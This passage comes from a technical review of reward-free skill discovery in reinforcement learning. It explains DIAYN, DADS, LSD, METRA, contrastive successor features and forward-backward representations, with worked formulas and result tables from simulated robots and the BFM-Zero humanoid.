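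| Hopper | 1,000 to 3,000 | At least 1,000 for hopping or standing throughout; 100 to 1,000 for bold hops and backward dives; under 100 for immediate falls |
| Ant | 700 to 2,000 | None above 1,000 |

The task rewards for Hopper and Ant include a bonus for staying up, so an agent can score well with little or no movement. A Hopper that only stands still scores as much as some agents trained to hop. On Ant, an untrained skill that does almost nothing scores close to 1,000, and DIAYN's skills mostly score less because they put effort into walking in curves. HalfCheetah has no such bonus, so its high scores come from running.

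"Diversity Is All You Need" also compares DIAYN's skills with a single policy trained by VIME, an earlier method that gives a bonus for exploration. The test measured running forwards, jumping, and moving away from the starting point. For each measure, some DIAYN skills did well, while the VIME policy did poorly on all three. The comparison favors DIAYN, though, because one policy can hardly be good at all three and DIAYN had a set of skills to choose from.

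### What "solving the task without reward" means

The paper's abstract states that DIAYN can learn a skill that solves a benchmark task without ever receiving the true task reward. This is true of the training, but selecting that skill still requires the reward. Training produces 50 skills, and nothing in the method indicates which one solves the task, so someone has to run them all, score each with the task reward and keep the best. Whoever wrote the reward therefore still decides what counts as a solution. Running each skill for one episode of 1,000 steps takes 50,000 steps with the reward, far fewer than the million or so that training can take, and the agent learns nothing from them.

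The learned skills are more likely to include a solution for some robots and tasks than for others. HalfCheetah can move only forwards or backwards, so a set of skills that differ in speed will almost inevitably include running forwards fast. Ant can move in any direction, and none of its learned skills moved it in a straight line. The Ant benchmark requires movement in one particular direction, but DIAYN's objective favors neither that direction nor walking in a line.

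*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the state. In these environments, every skill that maximises the mutual information is the best possible policy for some reward. But outside special cases, there can be no more distinct skills than states, however many codes the designer provides. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means at most 10 distinct skills, while as many as 4¹⁰ policies, about a million, can be best for some reward. The best skill for a given task will therefore often be worse than the best possible policy.

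The same paper has a more favourable result, which is that the distribution of visited states, averaged over all the skills, is the best starting point for adapting to an unknown reward in the worst case over possible rewards. The proof assumes an idealised learner that can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state. Real algorithms adjust a network's parameters and must learn by trial how this changes the states the agent visits.

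### Fine-tuning and choosing between skills

Eysenbach and colleagues tested whether a learned skill is a useful starting point for training on a task in HalfCheetah and Hopper. They took the skill with the highest task reward, trained it further on that reward with SAC, and compared it with SAC trained from a random start. The pretrained agents learned substantially faster but reached about the same final performance, which is consistent with the skill replacing only the early part of training.

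They copied over both the policy and the network that estimates future reward. Copying the network made learning faster still, which is surprising because it had learned to predict the pseudo-reward rather than the task reward. For the best skill, the two rewards turned out to be close. The comparison leaves out the steps spent on learning the skills. That is fair if simulation is fast and the reward is hard to obtain, for instance because a person has to provide it, or if many tasks share one set of skills. For a single task with a reward already in code, learning the skills first may not reduce the total number of steps.

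A harder use is to combine skills. Here a second policy, the controller, learns from the task reward, but its actions are skills: it picks one, lets it run for a while and picks again. The easiest case was the point in the box, where the skills covered the space so well that the controller had to choose only once to reach a goal. Two harder tasks followed:

- HalfCheetah had to run over hurdles 25 cm high, placed 3 m apart.
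- Ant had to visit the corners of a square with 4 m sides in a set order, starting from the centre and returning to the first corner at the end. It received 1 for coming within 50 cm of the correct corner and nothing otherwise, so the most it could earn was 5.

The second reward is very sparse. The full route is about 19 m long and the first corner is nearly 3 m away, so an agent that moves its joints at random is unlikely to earn anything. A controller that chooses among skills for walking in different directions is far more likely to reach the first corner. Eysenbach and colleagues report that controllers using DIAYN's skills solved such tasks, though on Ant they partly specified what the discriminator should count as different.

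Later work supports the approach on a larger scale. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) trained a controller and its skills together on MiniHack, a set of tasks built from the dungeon game NetHack. One skill learned from the task reward and the others from a DIAYN discriminator. The agent learned more slowly than one whose skills had hand-written rewards, but reached a similar final score. It did much better than an agent without separate skills. Because the task reward was present from the start, the experiment tests distinguishable skills as a supplement to a reward, not a replacement for it.

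### Imitating a pose

The discriminator has a use of its own after training. Given a recording of the states that an expert passed through, it can pick out the skill most likely to have produced them:

chosen skill = the z with the largest product of q(z | s) over all recorded states

This needs no task reward because the expert demonstrates what to do. It doesn't need a record of the expert's actions either. The program only has to compare 50 products, so it needs no further training.

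Eysenbach and colleagues first tested this imitation method on HalfCheetah with four expert poses. The chosen skills imitated the expert standing upright, the one flipping onto its back and the one standing on its nose, but failed to imitate the one doing a handstand. The method can only select from skills the agent has already learned, and even the closest may be a poor match.

A larger test used 600 recordings from the pole and the car in the valley, and measured the distance between the recorded states and those of the imitation. DIAYN with 50 skills came closest. A version with a weaker bonus for random actions was slightly worse, and versions with a learned distribution over skills or only 5 skills also did worse. In every version, imitations were more accurate when the discriminator was more confident, so a user could check its confidence first and not run a skill that probably won't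 match.

The experts in this test were skills from other DIAYN training runs, so DIAYN was imitating the sort of behaviour it produces itself. A recording of a person steering the car might have been much harder to match. DIAYN's failure to imitate the handstand is weak evidence of this.

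## Why do distinguishable skills often cover little ground, and what corrects this?

DIAYN rewards skills that a discriminator can tell apart, even if they differ only slightly. Suppose the Ant robot has two skills, each of which makes it stop at a different spot, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. If the spots are 1 cm apart, a discriminator that sees only where the robot stopped is wrong less than once in a million tries. The mutual information between skill and stopping position is then within about a millionth of its maximum, ln 2. Moving the spots 10 m apart would require the robot to learn to walk, but could add only that last millionth.

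Mutual information has no notion of distance. It stays the same if every distance in the environment shrinks by a factor of a thousand, so it has many equally good maxima, and training tends to find an easy one. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained DIAYN on Ant with continuous skill codes, and the robot learned to hold various postures without going anywhere. The discriminator could read the skill from the angles of the joints. (In the original experiments, which used 50 separate codes, Ant did walk along curves.)

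A common remedy is to show the discriminator only the robot's position on the floor. In practice this encourages movement, although the calculation above still applies. But someone has to decide that position is what matters, and the agent then has no reason to learn skills that differ in any other way.

### Predictable skills

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, changed what the skill should be informative about. Their method, DADS, maximises the mutual information between the skill and the next state, given the current one:

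I(S′; Z | S) = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, Z)

The first term is high when different skills lead from the same state to different next states. The second is low when each skill's next state is easy to predict. DADS has no discriminator. It trains a network q to predict the next state from the current state and the skill, and the pseudo-reward is

ln [q(s′ | s, z) / average of q(s′ | s, zᵢ) over randomly drawn skills zᵢ]

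If the network assigns the actual next state a density of 8 under the current skill and an average of 2 under random skills, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. The reward is zero for a movement that every skill makes.

The DADS objective discourages HalfCheetah from flipping because the landing is hard to predict, whereas HalfCheetah had learned to flip with DIAYN. With DADS, Ant rarely flipped over and the humanoid learned stable gaits. On Ant, repeated runs of one DADS skill stayed closer together than repeated runs of one DIAYN skill. A controller could combine the DADS skills to reach a goal, but not the DIAYN skills, which were too erratic.

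In those comparisons, Sharma and colleagues restricted both methods' networks to the robot's position. DADS still maximises mutual information, so its objective also doesn't account for distance. Park, Choi and colleagues found that without this restriction, DADS also learned only postures on Ant.

### Rewarding distance

Their own method, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), starts from Variational Intrinsic Control, which predicts the skill from the first and last states. Let φ be a network that turns each state into a short list of numbers, and let φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), the change over the episode, be the prediction of a continuous code z. Apart from a constant, the objective is then

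−½ ‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖² = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z − ½ ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first term on the right rewards moving in the direction z, as measured by φ. The second penalises moving far, so LSD drops it. That alone would let φ inflate its outputs without the robot moving, so LSD also requires

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

for every pair of states x and y. This is a Lipschitz constraint, and it means that φ may shrink distances but never stretch them.

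In the example of the two skills, let their codes be +1 and −1, with position measured in metres and the robot starting midway between the two spots. Each skill then earns at most 0.005 if the spots are 1 cm apart, but can earn 5 if they are 10 m apart. Park, Choi and colleagues report that LSD covered more ground than earlier methods in five simulated environments and did best on seven later tasks.

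LSD's weakness is how it measures the distance between states. The distance depends on the units, so measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would make travel matter more relative to joint angles. With images, the distance can be meaningless. In a black image of 64 by 64 pixels with a white square of 4 by 4 and pixel values from 0 to 1, moving the square 4 pixels to the side changes 32 pixels, which gives a distance of √32, or about 5.7. Moving it 50 pixels gives the same distance, and brightening the background by 0.1 without moving the square gives 6.4.

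*COLLIE* (2026), a later paper on skill learning, lists two other distance measures that researchers have tried. Controllability-aware skill discovery (CSD) treats a transition as long if a learned model assigns it a low probability. METRA measures distance in steps.

### Deriving METRA

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another, and derives the reward from a measure of dependence that takes distance into account.

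Mutual information compares the joint distribution of skills and states with the distribution produced by pairing the same skills and states at random. It uses the KL divergence, which depends on how probable each pair is but not on how far apart the states are. METRA replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. This gives the Wasserstein dependency measure.

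In the example with two spots, shuffling puts half of the pairs at the wrong spot, so undoing it means moving half the probability across the gap. If only distance between states counts, the measure is 0.5 cm for a 1 cm gap and 5 m for a 10 m gap, while mutual information is ln 2 for both.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a robot, so Park, Rybkin and Levine simplify it in four steps:

1. A standard duality theorem turns the least distance into a maximum. A function f gives each pair of state and skill a score, and the measure is the highest possible value of (average score of real pairs) − (average score of shuffled pairs). The score may not change faster than the distance between pairs.
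2. They write the score as φ(s) · ψ(z), with one network for the state and one for the skill. With long enough lists of numbers this can represent any continuous score. They limit φ and ψ separately, which isn't quite the same as limiting f.
3. They consider only the last state, s_T, and write φ(s_T) as φ(s₀) plus all the changes along the way. The φ(s₀) part cancels, because the starting state doesn't depend on the skill.
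4. They set ψ(z) = z and choose codes that average to zero. The average score of the shuffled pairs is then zero as well.

What remains is the sum of (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)) · z over the episode, averaged over skills, so each step has the

pseudo-reward = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

LSD uses the same formula, which follows from the same derivation with ordinary distance. METRA differs in requiring that φ separate two states by no more than their temporal distance. To meet this constraint, it is enough that φ never moves by more than 1 in a single step, so no one has to know the shortest path between every pair of states. If two states are k steps apart, each step on the shortest path moves φ by at most 1, so φ moves by at most k between them.

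Suppose z is (1, 0) and a step moves φ by (0.8, 0.6). The step has the maximum length of 1, but the reward is only 0.8, the part that lies in the direction of z. If the robot needs five steps to get into a posture, it can earn at most 5 in total from doing so, however long it holds the posture. If it walks away as fast as possible for a full Ant episode of 200 steps, it ends up 200 steps from its start and can earn up to 200. (These totals ignore discounting.) Rocking back and forth earns no net reward, because the changes cancel as in potential-based shaping, with φ(s) · z as the potential.

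Training alternates between φ and the policy. In each round, the program runs several episodes with random codes, then adjusts φ to increase the total reward, with a penalty for steps longer than 1. The weight of this penalty rises when φ exceeds this limit too often. SAC then trains the policy on the resulting reward.

### Why counting steps works on images

The number of steps between two situations doesn't depend on whether the agent receives joint angles or a picture. If the white square moves at a limited speed, crossing 50 pixels takes longer than crossing 4, although the before and after images differ by the same amount in pixel values. The program doesn't need to measure the number of steps, because any two successive images in its recordings are one step apart.

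The images still have to show where the robot is. Park, Rybkin and Levine coloured the floor with a gradient so that the agent could infer its position. On a plain floor, with a camera that follows the robot, two distant places could look identical, and φ would give them the same output.

A φ with few dimensions can't represent everything, so it keeps whatever takes longest to traverse. With two dimensions, it learned to encode position on the floor, both for Ant and for a humanoid that saw only images. METRA resembles principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which it varies most. A simplified version of METRA with a linear φ is equivalent to principal component analysis.

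Distance in φ is assumed to be the same in both directions, which may cause trouble where temporal distance depends on direction. If a robot can drop off a ledge in 10 steps but needs 200 to climb back, φ can place the two states at most 10 apart.

### Where METRA travelled and others didn't

The tests compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments. In the four with walking or running robots, coverage meant the number of unit squares the robot reached, or unit stretches of track for HalfCheetah. For the skill-learning methods, a square or stretch counted if any of 48 random skills reached it. In the fifth environment, a kitchen with a robot arm, coverage meant how many of six tasks, such as opening the microwave, the arm happened to complete.

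| Environment | Observation | METRA's codes | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 18 numbers | 16 separate codes | LSD learned to travel; pure exploration covered only part of the track |
| Ant | 29 numbers | 2 continuous numbers | LSD learned to travel; pure exploration covered only part of the floor |
| Quadruped | Images | 4 continuous numbers | None learned varied ways of getting around |
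| Humanoid | Images | 2 continuous numbers | None learned varied ways of getting around |
| Kitchen | Images | 24 separate codes | Most exploration methods completed every task at some point |

METRA had the best coverage in most of these environments, over eight training runs each. It was also the first method to learn varied locomotion from 64-by-64-pixel images of the quadruped and the humanoid.

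Pure exploration fails on Ant even though the observation is only 29 numbers. The methods that failed include prediction-error curiosity, random network distillation and the nearest-neighbour reward of *Behavior From the Void*, all covered earlier in this report. The reason may be that Ant has so many postures to discover without leaving the spot. It has eight joints, and if each has ten distinguishable angles, there are 100 million postures. The videos show mostly chaotic movement.

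The comparison favored the exploration methods by counting every square they reached at any time during training. But it counted only position, so an agent got no credit for discovering new postures. The two groups also used different learning algorithms, and Park, Rybkin and Levine compared them by computing time. The result shows that seeking novelty is a poor way to get Ant to travel, but not that it is a poor way to explore in general.

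They then tested whether the skills were useful. A controller learned to choose among them on five tasks, with the skills themselves frozen:

- HalfCheetah had to reach a point up to 100 units away in either direction.
- In a separate task, HalfCheetah had to jump hurdles.
- Ant had to reach four goals in a row, each up to 7.5 units away along each axis.
- The quadruped had to reach a point within the same range.
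- The humanoid had to reach a point up to 5 units away along each axis.

METRA was best or close to best among the skill-learning methods on all five. It can also reach a goal g without a controller by choosing the code that points from φ(s) to φ(g). It beat LSD, DIAYN and LEXA on five tests of reaching goals this way. Ant's goals were up to 50 units away along each axis. LEXA, which trains a separate goal-reaching policy using data from an exploring agent, did poorly on Ant and the humanoid.

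### Was mutual information really the problem?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, accept these results but dispute the explanation. They argue that METRA is itself close to a mutual information skill learning (MISL) method, with one change that makes it explore.

Their argument begins with how METRA trains φ. A known lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions is

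average of Δ · z − average of ln (average of exp(Δ · z′) over random codes z′)

where Δ = φ(s′) − φ(s). Methods that use such a bound are called contrastive, because they contrast real pairs with random ones. The first term pulls each step's Δ towards the skill that produced it, and METRA has the same term. The second pushes Δ away from codes that had nothing to do with the step. METRA has no such term, but it does limit the length of Δ.

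The two turn out to be nearly the same. Suppose the codes are spread evenly over all directions in d dimensions and have length 1. Then Δ · z′ averages zero, and its square averages ‖Δ‖²/d. For small Δ, the logarithm is therefore about

‖Δ‖² / (2d)

which is a penalty on length, like METRA's. With d = 2 and a step of length 1, the approximation gives 0.25 and the exact value is 0.236. On a trained Ant, Zheng and colleagues measured a slope of 0.231 where the formula predicts 0.25.

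The match is exact only for one weight on the penalty, whereas METRA adjusts its weight during training. The derivation also assumes that METRA limits the average squared length of a step, so that short steps can make up for long ones. METRA's loss actually caps the credit for a short step at 0.001. Zheng and colleagues ignore the cap because the number is small, but without it short steps would count in full. Their measurements still support their derivation. After 20 million steps of training on Ant, the squared length averaged 0.988 but varied from step to step, so φ did not obey the limit everywhere. In practice, METRA therefore learns only a rough map of temporal distances.

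More direct evidence comes from replacing METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound. On Ant, coverage was as good as before.

Earlier methods such as DIAYN train the policy and the discriminator on the same bound, but METRA's policy receives only the first term, Δ · z. The omitted term, which Zheng and colleagues call an anti-exploration term, would have subtracted more for longer steps, so leaving it out gives the policy more incentive to make large changes in φ. In two dimensions, a step of length 1 in exactly the direction of z earns 1, whereas the full bound would give about 0.76.

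Contrastive Successor Features (CSF) is a simpler method based on this analysis. It trains φ on the contrastive bound and gives the policy the same pseudo-reward as METRA. It predicts successor features, a vector holding the discounted sum of future changes in φ, instead of a single number for future reward. The dot product of this vector with z is the expected return. CSF has three fewer settings to choose than METRA and one new one, a weight on the second term of the bound. The experiments used a weight of 5, and coverage on Ant fell when it was 1 or less.

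The table compares the two methods over ten training runs each. Robobin is a robot arm that reaches for objects and pushes them.

| Environment | Coverage | Reaching goals without training | With a trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | About equal | CSF better | CSF better |
| HalfCheetah | About equal | About equal | METRA slightly better on goals, about equal on hurdles |
| Quadruped | METRA better | METRA slightly better | METRA better |
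| Humanoid | About equal | METRA slightly better | METRA slightly better |
| Kitchen | About equal | METRA slightly better | Not tested |
| Robobin | CSF much better | About equal | Not tested |

CSF thus matches METRA's coverage on four of the six and does roughly as well overall, which shows that an agent can learn far-reaching skills without the Wasserstein measure or METRA's constraint. But the experiments also support the original argument for METRA, that maximising mutual information is not enough to make skills cover ground. When Zheng and colleagues put the anti-exploration term back, so that the policy maximised the full bound on mutual information, CSF failed to discover skills. Mutual information works well for training φ, but the policy needs a different objective to travel far.

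The form of the score matters just as much. CSF did far worse with a more general network or either of two other standard formulas in place of (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z. The METRA and CSF papers therefore agree on the reward and disagree mainly about why it works. Both methods are also sensitive to the number of dimensions in the skill code, which the researchers chose separately for each environment. For the humanoid, METRA used 2 and CSF used 8. Neither method learned reliably in a MiniHack task with five rooms joined by corridors, where the actions are discrete, the layout changes and the agent sees only part of the map.

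### Skills that differ in rhythm

A reward for going far favors the fastest way of moving. METRA rewards a slow walk less than a run in the same direction, so its objective gives no incentive to keep both. With continuous codes, METRA also favors skills that move φ in a straight line. Discrete codes allow more variety, and on HalfCheetah they produced a backflip and a still posture as well as running.

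Repetitive movements such as walking are harder for METRA to reward. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that when the observation describes the robot's body but not its position in the world, a full stride returns the robot to the same posture and φ to the same value. METRA's total reward for the stride is then zero, the same as for standing still.

Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Skill Discovery*, reward repetition itself. Their skill code is a number L, and the skill should return to the same state every 2L steps. The network φ tries to place the states on a circle of diameter L. It pushes states that are L steps apart to opposite sides, and it limits each single step to

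L × sin(π / 2L)

which is the side of a regular polygon with 2L corners inside that circle. For L = 20, the polygon has 40 corners and each side is about 1.57 long. The only way to reach the opposite side in 20 steps is to go around the circle in equal steps. The policy's pseudo-reward is exp(−κ × error²), where the error is the difference between the actual step in φ and the ideal one, and κ sets how strict the reward is. With L = 20, Ant completed about five cycles of 40 steps in an episode of 200.

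The program finds the range of possible rhythms by trial. It starts with a shortest and a longest L. It widens the range at either end if the policy earns more than 90% of the maximum reward there, and can narrow it again if the policy earns less than 40%.

Park, Cho and colleagues then trained controllers on tasks that require a change of rhythm. HalfCheetah faced seven unevenly spaced hurdles, and Walker2D, a two-legged robot, faced nine. In another pair of tasks, the grip of the robot's feet changed every 100 steps. The table gives the average return and reported spread over ten training runs.

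| Task | DIAYN | DADS | CSD | METRA | Periodic Skill Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, hurdles | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 3.8 ± 2.0 |
| Walker2D, hurdles | 2.6 ± 0.5 | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 4.1 ± 1.3 | 3.1 ± 0.5 | 5.4 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah, changing grip | 13.2 ± 3.4 | 12.4 ± 2.9 | 12.5 ± 3.8 | 30.1 ± 13.1 | 43.4 ± 19.1 |
| Walker2D, changing grip | 4.6 ± 1.2 | 1.6 ± 0.1 | 5.3 ± 0.3 | 5.2 ± 1.6 | 8.7 ± 1.7 |

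The periodic skills had the best average result in every comparison, though runs on HalfCheetah vary so much that the advantage with changing grip could be partly luck. The tasks also suit the method, since a robot that can adjust its stride does better on uneven hurdles. The skills in this table were also learned with a task reward. Because a robot can repeat a movement on the spot, the researchers added a reward for forward speed to every method.

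Combining the method with METRA removes the need for that extra reward, because METRA already makes the robot travel. Simply adding the two pseudo-rewards failed because faster cycles move the robot further per step, so every skill ended up with the same fast rhythm. Once each method's φ also received the other method's code as input, the policy learned to vary direction and rhythm independently.

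### Reusing old experience

METRA also learns slowly from the data it collects. φ keeps changing while SAC reuses old episodes, so the code stored with an episode may no longer describe it. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic drift. Suppose the robot once walked north under the code (1, 0), and φ now represents the same walk as a change of (0, 50). The walk earns no reward under its old code, although it is an excellent example of the skill (0, 1).

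The GenDa method gives each stored episode a new code that points in the direction the episode now takes in φ. But φ could then map every episode to the same direction and all the new codes would fit perfectly, so GenDa adds a penalty when different episodes point the same way.

GenDa also addresses a fault that coverage doesn't measure: a skill can depend on where the robot starts. METRA's Ant always starts from the same point in training. When Park, Oh and colleagues started it elsewhere, the same skill code produced a different path, because the policy had tied its movements to absolute position. GenDa gives the policy a compressed version of the state that leaves out what φ already represents, which for a walking robot is largely its position. φ still receives the full state, so the skills can still differ in where they go.

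In the GenDa paper's comparison with METRA, CSF, DIAYN and another skill-learning method, GenDa had the best coverage in every environment, over four training runs each. It also learned meaningful skills for a simulated dog and a simulated fish, where the others failed. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) instead improves on METRA's coverage by using the symmetry of the robot's body. If Ant can walk north, rotating the same skill by a quarter turn should take it east. This method covered more ground than METRA, with less experience, on both Ant and a quadruped controlled from images alone.

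## How are behaviours learned without a reward put to use on a task?

A set of skills becomes useful only when someone sets a task, called the downstream task. Four main methods turn the learned behaviours into a policy for that task.

| Route | What happens when the task arrives | What still has to train |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Run every skill, score each with the task reward and keep the best | Nothing |
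| Fine-tune | Continue training a learned policy on the task reward | The policy |
| Control | A second policy learns from the task reward which skill to run and when | The controller |
| Compute | A formula turns the task reward into a code z, and the policy runs with that code | Nothing |

The DIAYN paper tests the first three routes, with the results described earlier. All three require the agent to act in the environment while it receives the task reward, for anywhere from a few episodes to very many. The last route needs only the reward function and stored states to apply it to. This is the aim of zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains without a task reward and can then produce a policy for any later reward without further training.

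### A common test for fine-tuning

Early papers on reward-free training used different tasks, learning algorithms and ways of scoring, so their results were hard to compare. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on the same tasks in the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*). Each agent trained for up to 2 million steps on its method's pseudo-reward alone, then for 100,000 steps on a task reward. The 12 tasks used three simulated bodies. A two-legged walker had to stand, walk, run or flip, a four-legged robot had to stand, walk, run or jump, and a robot arm had to reach one of four positions. A score of 100% meant matching an agent trained on the task reward for 2 million steps.

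| Family | Source of the pseudo-reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | Errors or uncertainty in predictions, as in curiosity and random network distillation | Competitive; curiosity did best from images |
| Data-based | Distance to the nearest neighbours, as in *Behavior From the Void* | Competitive; did best from joint readings |
| Competence-based | Skills that a network can recognise, as in DIAYN | Behind the others, and not the best on any task |

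The best methods reached 40% to 70%. When the agents received joint angles and speeds directly, starting from a random network worked about as well as most of the pretraining methods. Pretraining helped more when the agents received images, probably because the network had already learned to interpret them. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining left the fine-tuned score unchanged or lowered it.

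The test may underrate skill-based methods. It fine-tunes a single policy for a short time, so it doesn't measure the benefit of being able to switch between behaviours. Laskin and colleagues suggest that skill-based methods in particular may need a different way of fine-tuning. The eight methods also predate LSD and METRA, so the ranking provides little evidence about skills that move the agent long distances.

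The benchmark was hard at first, but *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) soon reported near-optimal scores from images with an agent that learns a model of its environment. It also points out that the environment is almost identical in both phases, which is a weakness in the test. A model learned during pretraining therefore stays accurate when the task is introduced, but a robot's model might not stay accurate once the robot leaves the laboratory.

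### Counting future visits

An agent can compute a policy directly only if it has recorded during training where each of its behaviours leads. For example, suppose a policy moves the agent from state A to B to C and then keeps it at C. With a discount factor of 0.5, the discounted visits from A are 1 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5 to C. These numbers are the policy's successor measure from A.

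The return under any reward is then the sum of rewards weighted by visits, as in Skalse and colleagues' proof about hackable rewards:

| | A | B | C | Return from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted visits | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| A reward for being at C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A reward for B and a penalty for C | 0 | 4 | −1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |

The agent didn't need any new experience for the second reward.

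The successor measure describes one policy, so it can be used to evaluate that policy under a new reward but not to find the best policy for that reward. It also can't be written out as a table for a robot with continuous joint angles.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, deal with both obstacles by training two networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a code z. The backward network B (no relation to the state in the chain) takes only a state. Each outputs a list of d numbers, and training aims for

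discounted visits to x = F(s, a, z) · B(x) × ρ(x)

The left side describes an agent that starts in state s, takes action a and then follows the policy with code z. On the right, ρ(x) is state x's share of the training data.

Now suppose someone supplies a reward r. The expected return is the sum of visits times reward over all states x:

return = sum of F(s, a, z) · B(x) × ρ(x) × r(x) = F(s, a, z) · [average of r(x) × B(x) over the data]

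The bracketed term, written z_r, doesn't depend on the state, the action or the policy. It condenses the reward function into d numbers, and calculating it takes one pass over stored states.

To find the best policy, Touati and Ollivier define the policy with code z as the one that always takes the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z in state s. If the code is z_r, this quantity is the expected return under r from taking a in s and then following the policy. The policy therefore takes the action with the highest such return in every state, which makes it optimal. If the networks were exact, this would hold for every bounded reward.

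Some rewards don't even need the average. To reach a goal, the code is B(goal). To reach the nearer of two goals, it is the sum of their two outputs. To reach a goal while avoiding certain places, it is

z = B(goal) − λ × (sum of B over the forbidden places)

where a person chooses λ.

The networks learn from a relation between successive steps. In the chain, the discounted visits from B are 0, 1 and 1. Halving these and adding one visit to A itself gives 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the visits from A. The loss enforces this relation on recorded steps:

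loss = average of [F(s, a, z) · B(x) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z) · B̄(x)]² − 2 × average of F(s, a, z) · B(s)

Here s′ is the state that followed s, a′ is the action the policy would take in s′, and x is an unrelated state from the data. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, used as fixed targets. The first term makes the prediction for x from s equal to γ times the prediction from s′. The second raises the prediction for s, where the agent already is. If the three states of the chain are equally common in the data, F · B from A should be 3, 1.5 and 1.5, which are the visits divided by each state's share of the data, 1/3.

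The loss contains no reward. Each update uses a new random z, so the networks learn about many policies from the same data. The data can come from any source, including an agent that seeks novelty.

### What a short code leaves out

Touati and Ollivier tested the method on two mazes, a simulated arm and the video game Ms. Pac-Man. With a large enough d (about 100 for Ms. Pac-Man), it reached goals about as reliably as agents trained specifically for that. It also reached goals while avoiding forbidden places, although they showed this with example paths rather than success rates.

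When the code had only 25 numbers, the agent in the grid maze often stopped right next to its goal. A short code keeps the broad shape of a reward but loses some of the detail. It can also lose a reward entirely. Suppose B gives the same output for the last two states of the chain, and the two are equally common in the data. A reward of 1 for one state and −1 for the other then averages to a code of zero, the same code as for no reward.

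*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that an exact solution needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action, and a robot has infinitely many combinations. With fewer numbers, the predicted return for some rewards is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. This is partly because the error scales with the reward, but no amount of training removes the error.

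Touati and Ollivier give a guarantee for inexact networks. If the average error in F · B is at most ε, the policy's return is within 3ε × (largest reward) / (1 − γ) of the best. This bound can be uninformative even when the error is small. With γ = 0.98, the correct values of F · B average 50, so an error of 1% means ε = 0.5. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the loss is then 75, which is more than the highest possible return of 50.

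Training has a further difficulty, because F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F. Zheng and colleagues found that the standard convergence proof doesn't apply, and that the method can struggle to converge even on small problems. Their one-step version learns the successor measure of one fixed policy, the one that collected the data. For a new reward, it picks the action that would be best if that old policy chose every later action. This single round of improvement can fall short of the best policy. Yet the one-step version scored 24% higher on average than the original method across ten sets of simulated tasks, which suggests that unstable training lowered the original method's scores more than skipping further rounds of improvement would.

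### BFM-Zero on a real humanoid

A behavioural foundation model is a model that can produce policies for many tasks on request. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one with forward-backward representations for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 driven joints, and ran it on the physical robot.

The training has no task reward, but it uses human movement and hand-written penalties. The movement comes from LAFAN1, a collection of 40 motion-capture recordings lasting about 2.4 hours in total, which the researchers mapped onto the robot's body. The recordings contain poses and speeds but no motor commands. The robot practises in 1,024 parallel simulations for about 192 million steps, or 44 days of movement at 50 commands a second. Its policy maximises

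F(s, a, z) · z + style term + penalty term

The style term comes from a discriminator trained to distinguish the robot's movement from the recordings. The penalty term covers six faults, with weights of 10 for approaching a joint's limit, 4 for rolling an ankle, 2 for slipping feet, 1 for contact between parts of the robot's own body, 0.4 for tilted feet and 0.1 for abrupt changes of command. Without these penalties, scores in simulation stayed about the same, but the real robot became highly unstable.

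The policy receives only what the real robot can measure, along with a short history. F and B also receive exact information from the simulator, since only the policy has to run on the robot. The simulator varies the robot's mass, the friction and the sensor noise, and occasionally pushes the robot.

A user can then specify a task as a pose, a motion or a reward. For a pose, the code is B(pose). For a motion, it is the sum of B over the next few frames, so it changes as the motion proceeds. For a reward, it is the average of r × B over 400,000 stored states. Li and colleagues tested 24 rewards for standing, walking, turning, crouching, sitting, raising the arms and combinations of these. Each reward gives between 0 and 1 per step for 500 steps, so the maximum score is 500.

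The table compares the deployable model with a privileged one that trained without variation in the physics and whose policy also received exact information from the simulator. The errors are in radians and combine all 29 joints; an error of 1.1 corresponds to about 12 degrees per joint.

| Model | Tested in | Error in following motions | Error in holding poses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
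| Privileged | Training simulator, fixed physics | 1.07 | 1.03 | 299.3 |
| Deployable | Training simulator, varied physics | 1.10 | 1.14 | 221.9 |
| Deployable | A second simulator, varied physics | 1.08 | 1.10 | 207.3 |

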